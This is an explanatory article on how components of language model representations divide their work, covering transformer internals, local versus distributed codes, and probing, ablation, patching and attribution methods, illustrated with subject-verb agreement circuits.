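# Division of labour among the components of language model representations

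## What are the components, and what would a division of labour among them be?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. It encodes text as long lists of numbers, or vectors, called representations, and many parts of the network contribute to each one. The division of labour among these parts is the extent to which they do different jobs. One part might track whether a noun is singular or plural while another tracks which language the text is in, or every part might contribute a little to everything. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether information in the brain lies in single nerve cells or only in the activity of whole populations. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel split in research on language models, between a tradition of looking for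 meaningful single units and one of looking for meaning in the vector as a whole.

A component here is any part of a model's representation or computation that a researcher separates out for study. Some components are pieces of the architecture, and others exist only because an analyst picked them out. We can see most of them by following one token through a model.

### One token's path through a transformer

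Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists", which a competent model continues with "has" and not "have". The subject, "report", is singular, but the nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural, so a model that used only the last word would get the verb wrong.

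The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (we treat "Impressionists" as one token here). It then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage the vector at the last position contains no information about "report".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

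stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP block works on the sum of the first two terms. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every earlier block. Researchers say a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" when it adds its own output. One kind of component in the stream is a native axis, which is a single coordinate as the model stores it. Another is a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates, such as 0.6 times the third minus 0.8 times the tenth. A property of the text may vary along a direction even if no single coordinate follows that property.

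Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head does two separate things. To find out where to read from, it multiplies the current position's vector *x*ᵢ by a query matrix and each available position's vector *x*ⱼ by a key matrix, and compares the results:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*x*ᵢ*W*_Q) · (*x*ⱼ*W*_K) / √*d*ₖ

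Here *d*ₖ is the length of the key vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Then the head multiplies each *x*ⱼ by two further matrices, value and output, takes the weighted sum, and adds it to the stream at position *i*. The query and key matrices determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. In the example, a head at the position of "Impressionists" that helps to produce "has" would put a heavy weight on "report" and copy a direction that encodes "singular". Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common head sizes, which are small enough that two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap at all.

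The MLP block treats each position on its own. Its hidden units are the MLP neurons, and "neuron" without qualification always means one of these. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that activation:

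contribution of neuron *u* = *g*(*x* · *w*ᵢₙ) × *w*ₒᵤₜ

Each neuron has a pattern that makes it active and a vector that it writes when active. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, and GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in total.

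After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because every block only ever added to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum: so much from the embedding, so much from each head, so much from each MLP block. An analyst can ask how many points a given head added to "has" over "have". (Transformers also rescale the stream before each block, so the sum is exact only if one holds that scaling fixed.)

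This account of what each component did covers only direct contributions. In a simplified model with two layers, one head in each, and fixed attention, multiplying out the computation gives four paths from input to output: straight through, through the first head, through the second head, and through the first and then the second. The fourth path depends on both heads. A head may therefore matter even if it adds nothing directly to the score of "has", because a later head uses its output.

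There is also the matter of space. Halfway up a 50-layer model, on the arithmetic of Elhage and colleagues, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and as many neurons again lie ahead. They cannot each have a coordinate to themselves. Whatever division of labour exists among neurons has to pass through a channel that they share. (The Backpack, a different design, adds one more kind of component, the sense vector, of which it learns several for each vocabulary item.)

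### Local, distributed and sparse codes

Here, a feature is any property of the input or of the model's computation that the representation encodes, and a unit is any single number in the network, whether a neuron's activation or the value along a native axis. How might units correspond to features?

The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. They contrast it with a distributed representation, in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. One of their arguments for distributed representations is that they help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of its chimpanzee pattern. If its gorilla pattern shares many of the same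 active units, the adjustment also makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. In a local representation, the chimpanzee and gorilla units share no connections, so learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect what the network infers about gorillas unless the designer adds another mechanism.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned the distributed view into a hypothesis about meaning, rejecting the idea that individual units have roughly the meanings of words. He argued that the operations between units are simple, so if the units' meanings were also simple, the network could not do anything as hard as answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In a model of English past tenses that he discusses, "go" is a large pattern over units for fine-grained sound properties, and no single unit means "go".

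Between the extremes lie sparse codes, in which a small set of units is active for any one item and different items activate different, partly overlapping sets. Capacity is the obvious reason to want them. With 100 units that are either on or off, a strictly local code distinguishes 100 items. A code that switches on exactly five units at a time distinguishes about 75 million, and one that uses every possible pattern about 10³⁰. The last kind, the dense code, has costs of its own, which Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, sets out in a comparison:

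| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items the code can represent | very low | high | very high |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
| Items it can represent at once | unlimited | several | one |

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what one counts as an item. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) describes several codes for coloured shapes, taken from Thorpe (1989). With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination. A second code needs only eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes. It is distributed with respect to objects, since a red circle activates two units, but local with respect to colours, since each colour has its own unit. A third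 code represents all 16 objects with four units by giving each object an arbitrary pattern of on and off, so no unit has to represent a colour or a shape.

The division of labour can also differ with scale. Hinton and his co-authors expected large networks to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each module, which they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Similarly, a language model could divide its work cleanly among attention heads but hardly at all among the coordinates those heads write to.

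### Polysemantic units and privileged bases

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features. Feldhus and Kopf note that single neurons in language models often do, which makes them hard to sum up in one description. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a representation encodes more features than it has dimensions. De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit may still have a role worth naming, because it can favour some features more strongly than a random mixture of all the units would.

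A basis is a choice of axes for describing a vector, and rotating the axes gives different numbers for the same vector. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from randomly rotated ones. Otherwise, the numbers along one of its axes are no more likely to be meaningful than the numbers along any other direction.

Ferrando and colleagues expect MLP neurons to be more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something on their own, because the nonlinearity makes the choice of axes matter. If a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second, with nothing in between, the intermediate axes are arbitrary. The intermediate vector can be rotated and the reverse rotation built into the second matrix without changing the output. This is no longer true in general if a function between the matrices sets negative coordinates to zero. For example,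 the function turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. A basis whose axes matter in this way is called privileged. It makes features more likely to line up with the axes, though some may not.

The residual stream has no such function acting on it, and every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation, so in theory its native axes are arbitrary. A feature along a random direction should then have about 1/√*d* of its magnitude on each of *d* coordinates, which is less than 3% for a stream of 1,280 coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that trained models don't fit this expectation, so we can't infer from theory alone how a real model uses its coordinates.

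### Four meanings of "specialised"

A specialised component does some jobs more than others. Researchers can call a component specialised on different grounds. It may respond selectively, with high values for some inputs and low values for the rest. A property may be decodable from it, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on the component's values) predicts the property correctly in new text. The model's output may depend on it, so that removing it changes the prediction. Or it may do one job and nothing else, which is what people often mean by "the plural neuron".

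A neuron can be perfectly selective for a feature without affecting the model's output. A hypothetical neuron could fire only on plural subjects but write along a direction to which every later matrix, including the unembedding, gives zero weight. A probe could read grammatical number from it without error, yet deleting it would change no logit. The neuron would have no other function only in the trivial sense that it has no function in the model.

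The second neuron fires on plural subjects and also on any French text. Without it, the model writes "the dogs barks". The output therefore depends on this neuron, but the neuron is polysemantic and fails the test of doing nothing else. Whether a probe can decode grammatical number from it depends on the test set. A probe that guesses "plural" whenever the neuron fires makes no mistakes on 1,000 English sentences, half of them with plural subjects. If we add 1,000 French sentences with the same balance, the probe gets 500 of them wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to 75%. A researcher who ranked neurons by selectivity would keep the first neuron and discard the second, even though the model needs the second for verb agreement.

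Decoding can also mislead when a probe combines several features. In Olah's 16-unit code, a probe can easily predict "red" by adding up the four units for red objects. But Olah thinks it is wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature, because its features are for red circles, red squares and so on.

A division of labour is a relation among components, so one component passing all four tests does not establish it. In *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) distinguish selectivity, which is how one unit responds across many inputs, from sparseness, which is how many units are active for one input. Their counterexample to equating the two is a set of perfectly correlated units. Each unit might respond to only a few rare inputs, so a study that examined them one at a time would find many specialists, but they would all specialise in the same thing.

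### Aggregate analysis

Many studies of representations never look at single components. An aggregate analysis is any measurement that pools them into one number or one vector, and the most familiar is the cosine similarity of two whole vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*_d*v*_d) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Every coordinate supplies one term of the sum, and the sum keeps no record of which term came from where. Compare (1, 1, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 1, −1) and then with (−1, 1, 1, 1). Both comparisons give 0.5. If the first coordinate encoded language and the last encoded number, the first pair would differ in number and the second in language, and the cosine would be the same. (A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the total.)

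Rotating two vectors together does not change their cosine similarity. This is useful when a representation's axes are arbitrary, because the measurement then leaves out only what has no meaning, and a researcher would learn no more from single coordinates than from random directions. But de Varda and colleagues conclude that when the axes are privileged, a measurement unaffected by rotation leaves out part of what the representation contains.

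## How can one show that a component has a particular job?

A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and does the opposite after "The parent". Suppose a researcher thinks one neuron is responsible for the plural verb. She can look at the text that activates the neuron, try to predict grammatical number from its activation, or change the activation and see whether the verb changes. These methods support different meanings of "specialised", and the evidence that is easiest to collect supports the weakest claims.

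Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Each item pairs the opening of a sentence with a copy in which the subject has the other number. Some pairs are as short as "The parents" and "The parent", and others put words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure is the logit difference:

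*m* = logit of the correct verb − logit of the same verb in the other number

For "The parents", *m* is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", so a positive *m* means that the model gives the correct verb a higher probability. A single logit would carry little information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference also cancels anything that makes both forms of the verb more likely.

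### What the component responds to

The simplest method is to run text through the model and record the component's values. For agreement, the researcher compares a neuron's average activation on plural subjects, singular subjects and, ideally, words that are not nouns. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for ten neurons in pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers. The activations were high on plural subjects, but about the same on singular subjects as on words that were not nouns. These neurons therefore detect plurals. If they had encoded both values of grammatical number, singular nouns should have stood out from other words too.

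A researcher with no hypothesis about a neuron's job can search a large body of text for the passages that activate it most strongly and read them. Feldhus and Kopf describe a 2023 project that automated this for every neuron of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the top passages for each neuron and wrote a description, such as "references to the 1980s". A language model then tried to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and true activations determined the description's score. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 wrote a poor one, or that the predicting model applied a good one badly.

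A convincing description can also be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied native axes, rather than MLP neurons, in the last layer of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. For each of several datasets, they looked at the sentences with the highest values on each axis. Axis 221 seemed to encode three different concepts across three datasets, and the average axis showed about 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the axes.

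They attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the fact that common datasets each cover only a small part of possible English. If similar sentences lie close together, the few sentences at the far end of any direction will often resemble one another, and a reader will find a theme in them. With another dataset, the sentences at the far end are different, so the reader finds a different theme. In our running example, a neuron that looks like a plural detector on news articles might respond to something else in recipes. Response profiles can show that a component responds selectively on the text tested, but not that the model uses the response.

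### What a probe can read from it

For agreement, a probe could take the vector at the position of "parents" and predict "singular" or "plural". Researchers can also use probes to rank coordinates. They train a linear probe, which adds up the coordinates with learned weights, and then sort the coordinates by the size of their weights. They usually check the ranking by training another probe on only the top 10 or 50 coordinates and reporting its accuracy.

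Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found two problems with this procedure. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, whose representations have 768 native axes (they call these neurons). Their 156 test cases combined nine languages, three layers and grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense. They compared the linear probe with a Gaussian probe, which models the values for each label as a bell curve, and took one ranking from each. A third ranking needed no probe. For an attribute with two values, it sorts the axes by the difference between two averages:

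*r* = |average value for plural words − average value for singular words|

The first problem is that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov gave each probe all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random one. In almost half the cases, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In many of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own ranking in the proper order. Judging by accuracy alone would then make the random or reversed ranking look better than the proper one.

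Part of the explanation is that a probe can memorise words. It may learn that "parents" is plural as a fact about that word, without finding any general sign of the plural. Researchers measure this with a control task, in which they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95% on grammatical number and 90% on the random labels, memorising could account for all but five points of its score on number. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the Gaussian probe generally had the higher accuracy, but it also memorised more.

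The second problem is that a model may not use the information it encodes. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked axes from the average for one value of an attribute towards the average for the other, then let the model continue. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word with the other value, such as a plural instead of its singular. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, shifting the top 80 axes ranked by differences in averages succeeded 40% of the time. The Gaussian ranking, which had looked better in many of the probing tests, succeeded 16% of the time with 140 axes shifted.

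In English agreement, small models show the same gap between the information a probe can decode and the information that affects the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke down the vectors of Pythia-70m with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Not all of the directions that marked plural nouns affected the verb when the researchers altered them. A probe could use any of these directions, so its success shows that number is decodable, but we need an intervention to learn whether the verb depends on the directions the probe used.

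### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the model runs and measuring the change in the prediction. The researcher runs "The parents" once normally and once with the replacement, then compares the two logit differences. The result depends on the replacement she chooses.

Setting a component's activation to zero can mislead, because zero may be an unusual value for that component. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 6 on plural subjects and 4 on singular ones. Its average is 5, so only 1 of the 6 on a plural subject reflects grammatical number. Zeroing removes all 6, and the later layers get a vector unlike any they received in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that the zero can then act as a strong signal itself. Zeroing can also make an irrelevant component look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models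 for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing one that has nothing to do with agreement may disturb later ones that do. With zeroing, the researchers in that work had to keep more components to preserve good performance.

Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a reference dataset, which is 5 in the example. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate one aspect of language. For the ablation to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the dataset must contain both kinds. If every subject were plural, the average would be 6, and the ablation would change nothing.

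The mean can also be an unusual value. If a neuron is 0 on every singular subject and 10 on every plural one, its mean over a balanced dataset is 5, a value it never takes. Resampling ablation avoids this by inserting the component's value from another randomly chosen input. If the original subject is plural, about half the draws will be plural too, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

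The ranking of these methods also differs between networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in networks that classify images, setting a component to zero did much less damage than setting it to its mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) suggests searching for the constant that hurts the model least, so that the remaining damage is not due to a poorly chosen replacement value. A simpler precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reran its main zero-ablation experiments with means.

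Yao and colleagues used mean ablation on a set of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b. Their sentences had the form "The guard near the doctors", and the normal gap between the right and the wrong verb was 3.48. (They measured it as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals the logit difference.) Ablation reduced it to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78

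So 78% of the model's preference for the right verb depended on these components. This is the third kind of evidence, that the output depends on a component, which a probe can't provide. But ablation doesn't show what the component contributed. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first MLP block at the subject, they damaged the model's behaviour in general, so a smaller agreement gap there would be weak evidence that the block handles grammatical number. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

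### Patching between paired sentences

Activation patching shows more specifically what a component does. The researcher runs the model on "The parent" and saves the component's value, then runs it on "The parents" with the saved value inserted. Since the two phrases differ only in number, whatever the component encodes about parents in general stays much the same. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the component carries information about number that the model uses.

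Yao and colleagues swapped the values of their 19 components in this way. The gap was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners, because the partners call for the other verb. After the swap it was −2.29, so on average the model had changed its mind about the verb:

sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 0.83

Swapping a value can have a much larger effect than deleting it. Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing with their shift between averages, which works on a similar principle to swapping. For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting 50 axes changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same 50 axes never did so, and it caused errors of any kind in only 1% of predictions. A researcher who tried only zeroing would have dismissed axes that can control gender.

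The direction of the swap matters too. Suppose two heads each carry a plural signal, and either signal is enough to produce "are". Inserting the singular value into one head while the model processes "The parents" changes nothing, because the other head still carries the plural signal, but inserting the plural value into one head during "The parent" switches the verb to "are". Ferrando and colleagues call the first test noising and the second denoising. Researchers who run both are less likely to miss a component that has a duplicate.

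A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. If *h* is the current vector, *h*′ the vector from the paired sentence and *u* a direction of length one, the patched vector is

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* + (*h*′ · *u*)*u*

This replaces the part of *h* that lies along *u* with the corresponding part of *h*′. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's behaviour even if the model does not store the feature along *u*.

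Patching one direction of a vector can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use that vector for the task. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones, and later layers ignore the first coordinate and choose the verb from the second. The second coordinate is always 0, so the model does not use this vector to determine number. Patching along the diagonal, *u* = (0.71, 0.71), from the singular sentence into the plural one gives (0, −1). The second coordinate now has a value that it never takes in normal use, and the verb may change. Patching the whole vector would give (−1, 0) and leave the verb unchanged. A successful patch of one direction is therefore more convincing when patching the whole component has a similar effect.

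### Gradient attribution

Testing every component by intervention is slow. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, and Yao and colleagues needed one or two seconds to test one set of components on their sentences. At that rate, testing every neuron separately at a single token position would take 36 to 73 hours. They could score all the neurons in about 40 seconds with gradient attribution, which estimates the effect of each intervention without carrying it out.

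The gradient ∂*m*/∂*v* is the rate at which the logit difference changes as a neuron's activation *v* changes, with everything before that neuron held fixed. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the change in activation between the paired sentences *x* and *x*′ gives the score:

attribution = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4, the attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Replacing 2.0 with 0.5 should lower the logit difference by about 0.6.

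The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, which is often false in a network full of nonlinear functions. Suppose our neuron acts only through a later neuron that is inactive. A small change leaves the later neuron inactive, so the gradient and the score are both zero. A full swap might still activate it.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations (Arora and colleagues used ten). Relevance patching (RelP), a newer method, holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values and needs only one backward pass. It outperformed integrated gradients in nearly all of Arora and colleagues' comparisons. When there is no paired sentence, they multiply the gradient by the activation itself, which amounts to comparing the neuron's activation with zero.

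An attribution score is a prediction of an intervention's effect, so it doesn't alone establish that the output depends on the neuron. Yao and colleagues used the scores to choose candidate neurons, then ablated and swapped them in the real model.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Agreement usually involves more than one component, so researchers also need to score a circuit, meaning a small set of components that together account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two members of the circuit, since it may matter at the subject and not at the verb. They use two scores. Let *m*(all) be the average logit difference of the intact model and *m*(none) the average when every candidate component is mean-ablated. *m*(circuit) is the average when only the circuit works normally, and *m*(rest) the average when everything except the circuit does.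 Then

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(all) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(all) − *m*(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower number means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 in favour of the right verb, and ablating everything brings it to 0. The circuit alone reaches 3.6, and the model without the circuit reaches 0.4. Faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9, so the circuit alone reproduces nine tenths of the full model's preference for the right verb. Completeness is 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.1, so only a tenth of that preference remains when the circuit is removed.

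The two scores do not have to add up to one. If the model without the circuit still reached 3.0, faithfulness would remain 0.9 but completeness would be 0.75. The circuit could do the job, but the rest of the model could do most of it too, so it would be a mistake to call the circuit "the" agreement mechanism.

Both scores should be read alongside the circuit's size, because a circuit that contains every component scores perfectly but explains nothing. Arora and colleagues came close to perfect scores on subject-verb agreement with a circuit of about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The scores also depend on the ablation method, so 0.9 under mean ablation doesn't mean the same thing as 0.9 under zero ablation. With mean ablation, they also depend on the dataset used to compute the averages.

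### Controls

Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so an ablation needs a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena and ablated the top 1% in seven models. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 points for a random 1%. The average fall in individual models ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 points, and the smallest was below the average for random units across the seven models.

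Claims about single units also need to be tested with a random rotation of the axes. The researcher multiplies all the vectors by the same rotation matrix and repeats the analysis. A linear probe that uses every coordinate can do as well as before, because its weights can compensate for the rotation. If the best single coordinates also predict number as well as before, the vectors encode number but the model's own axes have no special role in encoding it. This test matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its axes.

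Testing on held-out data can reveal whether components were chosen only because they happened to fit the original sentences. The subjects in Yao and colleagues' original sentences were all people, such as guards, doctors and farmers, so a neuron for plural professions would have looked like a plural neuron. They also tested the circuit on new subjects and verbs, on sentences with relative clauses, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia with subjects such as "walls" and "songs". On the Wikipedia sentences, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%, close to the original figures. The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Some of its neurons work at the last position before the verb and may depend on that word being a noun.

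These tests don't show that a component does nothing besides agreement, which is the fourth and most demanding meaning of "specialised". The hypothetical neuron that fires on both plural subjects and French text could pass them all. To look for other jobs, the researcher has to ablate the component and measure the damage on unrelated tasks, such as translation or arithmetic, and on ordinary text. Antverg and Belinkov included a small version of this control in their measure by checking whether the prediction was still the same word after its grammar changed. When they shifted 50 axes for Spanish gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, but only 37% were the same word with the wrong gender. The other 12% were different errors, so those axes affected more than gender. Even if the researcher finds no unrelated damage, the result covers only the tasks tested and can't rule out other jobs.

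## Do individual neurons have jobs of their own?

The first clear examples of single units with recognisable jobs came from recurrent networks, a common design for language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, at every step. Unlike MLP neurons, the units of this state carry information from one token to the next.

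*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a unit, one of 4,096 in a network trained to predict text, whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values fell into two well-separated groups, and a single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The paper takes the small difference as a sign that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment, but the difference would also be small if the other 4,095 units held a second copy of the same information. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing how well the other units classify reviews without the sentiment unit.

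Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ran a test of this kind for grammatical number. They used a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network whose units each have a memory cell, with 650 units per layer. They set one unit to zero at a time and checked whether the network still preferred the right verb. Two units stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points on subjects of the other number.

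The LSTM's update rule shows how a single cell can hold on to the number of a subject:

new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word. When the network reads a singular subject, unit 988's forget gate drops, clearing the cell, and its input gate opens to let in the new value. Over the next words, the input gate is mostly closed and the forget gate stays near 1, so the plural "cars" cannot overwrite the singular value from "boy". When the network has to predict the verb, an output gate releases the value, and the unit's output weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

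But no single ablation noticeably hurt performance on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on the whole network except the two number units, and it could still decode the subject's number for several words after the subject. Once a noun of the other number intervened, the probe was systematically wrong, because these other units encode the number of the latest noun. The network therefore used a nearly local code for the hard sentences and a distributed one for the easy ones. A researcher who tested only easy sentences would have concluded that no unit specialises in number.

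### What MLP neurons respond to

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) lists several types of MLP neuron that other researchers have found in transformers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) described three: dead neurons, which never fire; n-gram neurons, which detect particular tokens or short sequences; and positional neurons, which respond to a token's place in the text. Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found families of neurons that recur in independently trained GPT-2 models. This recurrence is useful evidence because a neuron that appeared in only one training run might be an accident of that run's random starting point.

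Most of these descriptions start with what a neuron responds to or which tokens it promotes. To learn whether a model's behaviour depends on a few identifiable neurons, we need to intervene on many neurons at once. For a long time, researchers expected to find no such dependence.

### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). They used four kinds of agreement sentence. The first two were like "The parents" and "The secretaries near the cars". In the third, the verb belongs to a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers", followed by "like"), and in the fourth, it comes after one ("The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does"). For each kind, they scored every component on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, mean-ablated the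 others, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

The circuit's minimum size depends heavily on which values in the MLP block are treated as neurons. An MLP block first computes 14,336 activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to produce a vector of 4,096 coordinates that it adds to the stream. Earlier comparisons treated those 4,096 output coordinates as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

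Suppose the verb depends on a single neuron. A circuit made of activations then needs only that neuron. But the neuron's output vector generally has some weight on every coordinate of the stream, and if its effect on the verb is spread evenly over them, a circuit made of output coordinates needs about 3,700 of the 4,096 to keep 90% of that effect. Arora and colleagues similarly hypothesize that activation circuits are smaller because the nonlinearity gives activations a privileged basis, which outputs lack. The attribution scores fit this hypothesis. Scores for activations were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top activations make up a large share of the total. The top-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring activations came from throughout the network.

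With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of the features learned by sparse autoencoders. Relevance patching (RelP) closed that gap. It computes the gradient in an altered copy of the model, which produces the same values as the original on the given sentence but responds differently to small changes. The copy treats the divisor as a constant when it divides the stream by its overall size. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so a head passes on changes in what it copies but not changes in which positions it attends to.

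The MLP block needs more care. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product of two readings of the stream, *a* and *b*:

activation = *a* × σ(*a*) × *b*

Here σ(*a*) is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a soft switch. RelP holds the switch fixed, but the remaining product of *a* and *b* causes double counting. If σ(*a*) = 0.5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the activation is 3. The gradient with respect to *a* is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives *a* a score of 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient with respect to *b* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which gives *b* a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The scores add up to 6, twice the true activation, and the error would double again at every further MLP block on the path. RelP halves the gradient at each product, which brings the sum back to 3. The scores in one layer then add up to the same total as the scores in the next.

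Because the attention weights are fixed, a neuron gets no credit if it matters only by changing where a later head attends. But Arora and colleagues used the copy with fixed attention only to choose the neurons. They ran the ablations on the original model, where a badly chosen set would have had low faithfulness.

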